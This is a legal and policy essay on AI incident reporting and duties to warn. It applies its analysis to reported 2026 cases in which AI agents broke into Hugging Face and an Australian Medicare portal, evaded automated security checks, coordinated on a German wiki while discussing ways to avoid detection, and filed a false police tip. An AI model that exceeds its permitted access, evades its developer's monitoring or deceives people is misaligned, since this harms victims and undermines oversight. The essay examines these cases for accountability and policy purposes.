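- Tampering with weights. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
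- Catastrophic harm. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The thresholds for a catastrophic risk are the same as in the whistleblower rules (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage). The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

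These thresholds leave out some alarming events. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell California unless somebody was later hurt. The bill's chapter on whistleblowers uses a broader version of the definition, which also covers thefts of weights that only damage property. The difference may be deliberate or a drafting error. The bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer has to decide for itself whether a model that ignored a shutdown command for ten minutes was out of control.

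The deception category is the only one that can apply when nobody has been harmed. It has an exception for evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. If testers instruct the hotel front-desk model to hide its actions from monitoring software, to find out whether it can, and it succeeds, the developer has nothing to report. Without the exception, developers would have a reason not to run such tests. The exception would not apply if the model hid a double booking during a test of how well it handles bookings, because that test was not designed to elicit deception. The developer would probably still have no duty to report, since hiding a double booking would hardly show an increased risk of mass casualties. Because the exception depends on what a test was designed to do, a developer relying on it would want a record of the test's purpose, written before the test.

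### California's 15-day deadline

A frontier developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Courts might read "discovering" to include what a diligent developer would have found, as the Supreme Court did in *Merck*. The report needs only the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to.

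If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The bill does not make clear whether the developer must also report to the Office of Emergency Services.

Members of the public can use the same reporting channel. The Office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from anyone else. All reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the Office and the attorney general can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027 the Office must publish an annual summary without names.

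Only the attorney general can sue over a missed report. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the bill sets no fine for failing to do so.

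Large developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could tell the state about dangerous behaviour that never becomes a reportable incident. But a company that carries out fewer assessments has less to report. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI raised this problem in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) and argued that such duties need minimum requirements for the assessments themselves. California's law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess internal risks, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A developer can face a penalty for not following its framework.

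### New York's 72 hours from a reasonable belief

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amendments brought it much closer to California's law, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. Arnold and Llerena say it defines a critical safety incident exactly as California's law does, and so does a similar Illinois law, SB 315.

New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or within 72 hours of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it did, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A court would probably count from whichever comes first, which will nearly always be when the developer learns those facts. A developer might argue that "or" lets it choose the later date,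 but that would make the reasonable-belief trigger pointless, because a company that has determined an incident occurred already has the facts to support believing it.

Under New York's wording, a developer cannot gain time by keeping an investigation formally unfinished, because the 72 hours run from when it learned the facts, even if nobody at the company had yet concluded that an incident had occurred. California's wording leaves that loophole partly open. But if an engineer never opens the log, the company may not have "learned" what it contains, while under a *Merck*-style reading of California's law it may have "discovered" those contents. New York's rule could therefore be stricter than California's for a log that staff have read and more lenient for one they have not. A regulator could still argue that a company learns what its monitoring software has flagged to it.

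In New York, reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. When there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours, in addition to filing the 72-hour report. The office may share reports with other agencies, including the attorney general, and must produce an anonymised annual report from January 2028. It can also make regulations, including ones that require more information after an incident.

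The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. People harmed by an incident cannot sue under the Act.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents. These are the models the EU considers powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. Providers must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities, and must include possible corrective measures. The Commission has published a reporting template and stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

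The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) sets out, starts with an incident or malfunction of an AI system. It must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

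The Act's threshold is much lower than the American laws' in one way, because serious damage to a single company's property can be enough. It is also vaguer, because a developer has to decide how much damage is serious without a figure like California's $1 billion. The law firm DLA Piper noted that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or only loosely described, which industry has widely criticised.

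The Code of Practice supplies the missing deadlines. It is a voluntary document that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, attributed the deadlines to Article 55, but they come from the Code. A company that has not signed must still report without undue delay, and can argue about what that means. Signatories have different periods for different kinds of harm:

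| Consequence | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, which is a lower standard than New York's reasonable belief. The Code makes early reporting easier by letting companies report in stages. The first report covers what the company knows, updates follow at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution. The company must keep these records for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the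 Code of Practice* (2025).

The Act does not list the cybersecurity category among the consequences it covers. A signatory whose model weights were stolen would have five days to report, but it could argue that the Act alone did not require a report until serious harm followed.

Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives the same ceiling for the separate reporting rules on high-risk AI systems. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could owe up to €600 million, several hundred times the largest penalty for a single violation in California or New York.

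### One accident, three deadlines

Suppose that in 2027 the hotel model, now running on a frontier model, controls the doors in a hotel where all three laws apply. On Monday 1 March it keeps a fire exit locked after staff tell it to open the door, and smoke seriously injures a guest. The hotel calls the developer that day. On Wednesday 3 March an engineer reads the log and sees that the model received the instruction and overrode it. On 10 March investigators rule out a faulty lock and formally conclude that the developer had lost control of the model.

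New York's report is due on 6 March, 72 hours after the engineer read the log, because she then had facts that support a reasonable belief. California's is due on 18 March if the developer discovered the incident when she read the log, or on 25 March if the state accepts that discovery came only with the formal conclusion. If a regulator decided that a diligent developer would have opened the log on the day of the call, the California deadline would be 16 March. The EU's Code allows 15 days for serious harm to health, so its deadline would be 18 March, counting from when the engineer saw the model's part in the accident. If the guest had died, the Code would allow ten days, until 13 March, and the American deadlines would stay the same.

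Whether the model still controls the doors could matter more than any of these dates. If it still operated fire exits in other hotels, the developer would probably have discovered an imminent risk of death, and both states would require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
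| Event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Harm needed | Bodily injury or catastrophic harm, except for some deception by a model | As in California | Serious harm, even to one person or company; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Trigger | "Discovering" the incident | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Awareness of the model's involvement, with at least a reasonable suspicion of causation |
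| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional, unless regulations add more | Updates every four weeks and a final report |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
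| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; anonymised summary from 2027 | Shared with other agencies at the office's discretion; anonymised summary from 2028 | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when New York's law was not yet in force. Under California's law, only the deception category could apply. The categories for model weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control do not, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena divided the deception category into three elements and doubted that the case met all of them.

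Arnold and Llerena thought it possible but unproven that the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents got around restrictions and used stolen answers in a test, but they may have been using every available means to complete the task without trying to hide anything. The exception for evaluations probably did not protect OpenAI, since the company had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The hardest element to establish was an increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argued that the intrusion did little damage and was far from an event that could cause mass casualties, and that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential for harm.

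The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in August the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, though they made less effort to avoid people. This later evidence strengthens the deception element, because evading OpenAI's own checks is close to what the definition describes.

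The argument that the incident involved a catastrophic risk is also stronger than Arnold and Llerena allow. The definition lists kinds of conduct that make mass harm a catastrophic risk, and the agents engaged in two of them, though not on that scale: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading their developer's control. California could argue that seeing a model do these things to a real company shows a materially higher risk than seeing it do them in a mock-up. OpenAI could answer that the event revealed an existing risk without increasing it, and that the agents were seeking test answers, not trying to cause damage. A court could accept either argument, so a report would have been prudent but was not clearly mandatory.

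This uncertainty is a defect in the law, as Arnold and Llerena argued. A report is supposed to give the government the facts it needs to judge whether an event was deceptive or dangerous, but under this definition the developer has to settle both questions before it knows whether it must report. If the developer decides that the event doesn't qualify, the state may never learn of that decision and so may never review it.

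The main difficulty in Europe is that the model had not been released. OpenAI attributed the intrusion mostly to an internal research model, and The Next Web noted that the Article 55 duties apply once a model is on the market. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before release, although not testing in real-world conditions. Experts therefore doubted that the Act applied, but a Commission official thought it could if a model broke out of its test environment and affected the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relayed a Euronews report. The official's view has some merit, because a test that reaches another company's live servers is no longer confined to the laboratory. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI described only the other one as pre-release.

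If the Act applied, the intrusion would fit its definition better than California's. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, so the Commission could call the result serious harm to property, and the intrusion would almost certainly be a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

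OpenAI told the Commission without waiting for an answer to these questions. On 23 July a Commission spokesman confirmed that it had received a notification, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* reported that officials later said both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them before going public. Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into three organisations. That means OpenAI notified the Commission no later than 21 July, a day after it linked its agents to the intrusion and well within the Code's five days.

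### The agents on a German wiki

OpenAI was much less forthcoming about another episode from the same period. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents presenting themselves as OpenAI systems turned DseWiki, a mostly inactive German site for programmers, into a message board. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages and attributed the edits to 3,103 agents, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. The agents stored results, swapped answers and left clues for later agents. Some tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

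The agents also discussed how to avoid detection. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, they mentioned Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and created backups when a moderator began deleting their pages in June. The researchers first identified the agents from clues such as their user names and server logs, which pointed to a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses.

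When Reuters broke the story on 4 September, OpenAI's officials had known about the wiki for weeks. Some employees had wanted to investigate closely but met resistance within the company, including from its legal advisers, according to the Reuters account in Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

OpenAI maintained that the episode was not a security incident and resembled cases it had already disclosed. It told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and so would not have belonged in a report on it. According to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*, OpenAI also argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training, testing or use. The company conceded, however, that its own disclosure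 practices needed to expand.

Its critics, including Tyler Johnston, who called for wider laws, replied that this showed why companies should not decide for themselves. Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, said that he and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. When the Commission confirmed that it had a report on the wiki, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

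OpenAI's point about the missing standard fairly describes American law, but it does not explain why the company would not answer a direct question from Congress. Its claim that the episode resembled earlier cases is weaker. DuPont made much the same argument to the EPA about its blood data, but in both cases the new information did more than repeat what was already known. In OpenAI's case, thousands of agents had cooperated for weeks on a stranger's website and resisted its moderator.

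Even so, the wiki episode probably fell outside all the definitions. No one was hurt, so in California only the deception category could apply. The episode fits the first part of that category at least as well as the Hugging Face incident does, because the agents discussed hiding their activity and getting around OpenAI's restrictions. But the second part requires a materially increased risk of mass casualties, and nothing on a programmers' wiki came close to showing that. In the EU, it would be hard to call unwanted edits to a dormant site serious harm to property. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, described the activity as a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. If Olejnik is right, the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches might apply, but only if the breach was serious.

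The case for reporting the wiki would be stronger if it were treated as a near miss. But under the Code, a near miss that shows a systemic risk has materialised can require a company to review its safety framework, not to file an incident report. The American laws do not mention near misses.

Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the Commission. CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* reported that a Commission spokesman confirmed on 7 September, three days after Reuters published its story, that it had. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported it. The spokesman's on-the-record confirmation is the stronger evidence that a report existed. Euractiv may have relied on an earlier position, or meant that OpenAI had not reported the episode when it should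 have.

### Reports and enforcement so far

In May, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, a software package repository. The researchers who revealed the episode alleged that the agents tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the repository for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. Euractiv reported that a Commission spokesman had confirmed that the AI Office knew about the episode but had received no formal incident report. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading the duty to report serious incidents fairly narrowly.

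The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By 1 September the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, according to EFE. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their models' intrusions, and that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies requests. The topics included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Hardwareluxx reported that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. Any decision would have to settle whether the Act covers unreleased models, which also matters to other developers.

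Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to California's Office of Emergency Services, or whether any developer has ever filed a report, because incident reports are exempt from the public records law and the first annual summary is not due until 2027. The state's November lawsuit concerns OpenAI's responsibility for the cyberattacks, not whether it reported them in time.

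Two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 did not change the reporting rules. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither requires a company to hire an auditor, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out. But an auditor who finds an unreported incident could make it harder for a developer to claim that it had not discovered one.

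### Proposals to widen reporting

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", with the recent hackings in mind. The recommendations, published on 18 November, would widen the class of reportable incidents and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, closing a gap that the Institute for Law & AI had criticised. The state could order an emergency shutdown of a model under the proposals, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). None of this is law yet, and legislators cannot introduce bills until 7 December.

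If the new definition dropped the requirement of injury, the Hugging Face intrusion would clearly qualify, and the wiki probably would too if "loss of control" covered agents that use outside websites without permission. But a wide definition is hard to combine with a short deadline. Developers and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of flagged episodes in September. If even 5% of 20,000 such episodes counted as a loss of control, the state would receive 1,000 reports, each written within two days by people still trying to contain the problem.

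Arnold and Llerena suggested reserving rapid reports for the small number of severe incidents, where the police or other agencies may need to act, and allowing slower or periodic reports for most others, including events like the Hugging Face intrusion. If a quick report would interfere with containment, a developer could send a brief notice first and a full account later. The EU's Code already works this way, and this approach would suit California better than a single 48-hour deadline for every kind of event.

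They also proposed making information reportable if it is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, rather than basing the test on injury or deception. Information could qualify because, for example, it is unexpected, reveals an advanced ability in biology or hacking, or exposes a failure of safeguards. The German wiki case would have met this test in September 2026. After dozens of similar cases it might not, and a regulator with power to update the rules could drop such events from the list. "Unexpected" is as open to argument as "deception", and the developer would still make the first judgment. But the argument would be about what the authorities already know, which a regulator can clarify by publishing examples.

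A wider reporting duty would be of limited use if reports remained as brief as California's. A report giving four short facts about the Hugging Face intrusion would have left out how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had received, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to demand such details and to investigate when a report omits them. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, went further and called for a legal duty to publish agent traces, the records of what engineers asked and what the agents did. Traces would help outsiders determine whether agents had tried to deceive anyone, which a company's summary cannot do. Publishing them in full would be risky, though, because these agents had read hundreds of stored secrets and used unknown security flaws. Giving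 regulators the complete traces and the public an edited version would avoid most of that risk.

The definitions also tend to assume that one system causes one event. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises draft EU guidelines on the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems for making this assumption. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which pushed prices up by reacting to one another without explicit coordination. The same problem arises with frontier models. None of the 14,666 wiki edits was serious alone, so a company that assessed each one separately would find nothing to report. A rule could avoid this by requiring developers to assess related events together, just as the FDA requires drug companies to analyse each new reaction alongside earlier ones.

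The authority that receives a report may not be the one that can act on it. Arnold and Llerena thought a state emergency office would often lack the expertise and standing to deal with a threat to national security, and criticised some state laws for restricting what officials can share from companies' assessments of internal use. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. If the United States signed one, American officials might learn about some incidents at American companies from European authorities.

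## When the people affected must be warned

A regulator that learns of an intrusion can investigate it, but usually only the owner can repair the computer that the intruder used, and the owner may not know that anything happened. Suppose the hotel front-desk model copies passport scans from a real hotel, and its developer promptly reports this to California's Office of Emergency Services. The report doesn't make the guests any safer until someone tells them or the hotel.

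### Why a report to a regulator is not a warning

None of the three frontier AI laws requires a developer to contact the victim. Officials who receive a report may pass on what they learn, but they may take weeks to do so or treat the report as confidential.

The EU's GDPR requires organisations to report most data breaches to the regulator, but Article 34 requires them to tell the people affected only if the risk to those people is high, because people who receive too many warnings start to ignore them. The message must be in plain language and must describe the likely consequences of the breach and what the organisation is doing about them. If the stolen files were encrypted and the thief has no key, the organisation does not have to warn the people affected.

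These rules bind the organisation that was responsible for the data. If a developer's model broke into a hotel's systems, the hotel would have to warn its guests, but it would have nothing to tell them until the developer told it about the break-in. Data-breach law barely covers that earlier notice from the developer to the hotel.

In the United States, the developer's duty would mostly depend on negligence law. People generally have a duty to warn strangers about a danger only if their own conduct created it, though they need not have been at fault. A lorry driver whose load falls onto a road at night, for example, has to take reasonable care to protect the cars behind. A developer whose model has broken into a hotel's server is in a similar position, but courts apply this duty mainly to physical injury and property damage. The developer could argue that it had no legal duty to warn the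 hotel if the only harm was that some files were no longer confidential. The ethical case for a warning is easier to make, since the developer is often the only party that knows.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, which runs Australia's national health insurance scheme, Medicare, also ran a public website with statistics on health spending. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model, running without the full safeguards of the company's released products, had to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model could not find the answer in published data, so it found a way into the non-public part of the service, ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's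 medical records.

Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, tabled in the Australian parliament in November, show what happened next. The dates below are Australian, and most come from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Information Age's account of the documents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal, after failing to get non-public data from another health agency |
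| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion, following a review of billions of past runs |
| 1 September | Sam Altman meets Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, and the intrusion does not come up |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Security staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
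| 14 September | Staff begin testing whether the flaw is real, and the head of security alerts other executives |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, and the agency tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have now heard |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
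| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report that relayed Guardian Australia's coverage, mentions the meeting on 1 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports the referral on 15 September, and KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* reports the briefing.

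Many reports gave the gap between the intrusion and the email as 84 days, counting from 18 June, the American date of the intrusion, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the gap was 83 days. Fortune's *Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says OpenAI took too long* (2026) described OpenAI as having waited nearly three months to disclose the breach, but the company could not have disclosed it before someone there noticed it, which took up to 54 days. At least 29 more days passed before OpenAI sent the email.

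The 54 days raise the question of whether OpenAI monitored its models well enough, which is a matter of reasonable care and constructive knowledge. In late May, its staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission, so closer monitoring in June was realistic. The 29 days are a matter of warning, and the company's monitoring does not excuse them.

Australian privacy law gives an organisation 30 days to assess whether a suspected breach of personal information is serious enough to require notification. That scheme did not apply to the portal, which held no personal records, but OpenAI's 29-day delay would have fallen within the limit. A similar rule for AI incidents would have allowed this delay unless it set a shorter period or a strict duty to notify as soon as the facts were clear.

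### What OpenAI was waiting for

OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This is a respectable reason in principle, because a false alarm would have sent a government agency searching its systems for a nonexistent intruder, and a vague warning would have left it unsure where to look. Public bodies use the same argument. After a contractor for a New South Wales agency uploaded flood victims' details to ChatGPT, the agency took more than six months to announce it, because it wanted to contact every affected person accurately. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* called slow disclosure "the bane of mandatory notification schemes".

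In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited four weeks and still sent a warning that was wrong or incomplete about credentials, which matter a great deal to a security team because stolen ones need replacing. On 10 September OpenAI emailed the agency that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September.

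Meanwhile the flaw stayed open, and anyone else who found it could have used it. To act, Services Australia needed to know only that outsiders could run commands on the portal's server, that a model had done so on 19 June, and roughly how. It could then have closed the flaw and searched its own logs, which were at least as good a source as OpenAI's transcripts on what data had left its systems. Validation by the developer matters most for facts that only the developer can establish.

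OpenAI came to a similar view. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised and conceded that it should have handled its response better. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to those affected, and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information" (quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon also said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated.

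The new practice appears feasible. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (2026) reports that, after the change, OpenAI told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. By October OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about unauthorised behaviour by its agents.

The same review found activity at three other Australian bodies, some of which would have needed a warning more urgently than others. In Victoria, agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system. That warning was urgent because anyone who found the key could use it until the owner revoked it, which could be done in minutes. In New South Wales, a public crime-mapping tool supplied the model with credentials, and the system behind it returned configuration files and job logs. The agency would want to know,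 but mainly so that it could fix the design. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents apparently downloaded only public material, and their attempts to get around access controls failed. The Institute's security staff might still have liked to know which controls the agents had tried to get around.

### The inbox that staff checked once a day

Albanese complained to Altman about how the warning was given as well as when. The email went to a mailbox for public tip-offs rather than to Services Australia's round-the-clock security operations centre, and nobody called a minister or the national cyber agency. According to Tom's Hardware, Gallagher acknowledged that the inbox was "looked at once a day" and attracted hoaxes, and that her side could have managed it better. Nobody read the email for 35 hours. A weekend followed, then two days of checks, and the national coordinator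 for cyber security heard nothing for nine days.

Ninety-two days passed between the intrusion and 19 September, when the prime minister's office knew about it. OpenAI failed to notice the intrusion for up to 54 of those days and then kept it to itself for at least 29. The Australian government took the last nine to pass the news upward, which was a long time for a warning about a live flaw. The government had not noticed the intrusion either, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

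Reasonable care in giving a warning includes some effort to make sure it arrives. OpenAI used the channel the agency had advertised for security problems, which is a sensible default for routine reports. But an unexpected message about a hacking AI, sent in the middle of the night to a mailbox full of hoaxes, needed a follow-up call within a day. Altman had also met the deputy prime minister nine days earlier, when OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for almost three weeks. Whether Altman knew is unclear. If he didn't, OpenAI had an internal reporting problem much like the one in May, when a team's observations did not reach the people running its tests.

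Marles played down the sensitivity of the data, which had since become public, and compared the portal's protection to a low fence that the agent had climbed without being asked. The episode is therefore a mild test of the duty to warn. If OpenAI's agents had reached patient records, four weeks of silence would have left patients exposed to blackmail or fraud with no chance to protect themselves.

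### A false tip in a murder case

At 11.27 pm on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information on unsolved killings. The model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It falsely wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message and Anthropic's explanation. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

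Anthropic discovered on 28 September that its AI, Claude, had submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police's unsolved murder website. It stopped the automated process that had produced the tip, and it told the police on 7 October. The police announced the tip themselves before Anthropic published a report on 9 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* confirmed the dates with a police spokesman. According to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and Anthropic also briefed the White House and every government agency involved in similar cases.

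| | From event to discovery | From discovery to warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | up to 54 days | at least 29 days | 83 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |

The totals are almost the same, but Anthropic warned the police about three times as fast once it knew. The police called the delay "in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable, and their complaint is mostly about detection. Nine days was still slow, because Anthropic could read the message's text and destination in its own records. By comparison, OpenAI told Hugging Face about the July intrusion on the same day it linked the intrusion to its agents.

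Anthropic described the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, which is true, but only because a spam filter caught the tip. If detectives had believed it, they might have wasted days, given a grieving family false hope, or suspected an innocent person who fitted the description. A developer deciding whether to warn should ask what the event could still lead to. On 28 September Anthropic had no way of knowing that the tip had gone to spam, so it should have assumed that a detective might be working on it.

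### The customs of reporting security flaws

Long before AI agents existed, security researchers developed customs for reporting problems to strangers. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a company's software tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes the details. Publishing first would tell attackers about the flaw while everyone was still exposed, but if the details were never published, the company could ignore it.

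The finder of a flaw usually sets a deadline for making it public. The CERT Coordination Center, a public clearing house for reports of software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes 45 days after it first contacts the vendor. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. These periods limit how long the finder will wait to tell the public, and none of them allows the finder to wait a month before telling the vendor.

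OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) follows the same pattern but does not commit the company to a publication date. OpenAI validates each finding, has a security engineer review the report, and sends it privately through the vendor's own channel where it can. It may publish without the vendor's consent if, for example, the vendor does not respond or there is credible evidence that someone is exploiting the flaw. It may also notify other bodies, such as national cyber agencies, in addition to the vendor or instead of it. The policy expressly gives nobody a right to rely on it.

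The email to Services Australia looks very much like a report under this policy. It described the matter as a "security vulnerability", went to the agency's mailbox for such reports, and offered supporting evidence. That may explain why nobody at either end treated it as an emergency. But OpenAI's model had also used the flaw it found on a live government server. After an intrusion like that, an organisation has to do more than install a fix. It also has to search for anything the intruder left behind, preserve evidence, replace credentials and work out whom else to tell.

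Validation is also less necessary after an intrusion. Checking a suspected flaw saves the vendor from chasing a mistake, but if a model has already run commands on the vendor's server, that is strong evidence that the flaw is real. Confirming that the log is genuine might take a day or two, and the victim can help answer the remaining questions, such as which files the model read. OpenAI's own policy would have let it alert the Australian Cyber Security Centre in August, and the centre would have known whom to contact at Services Australia.

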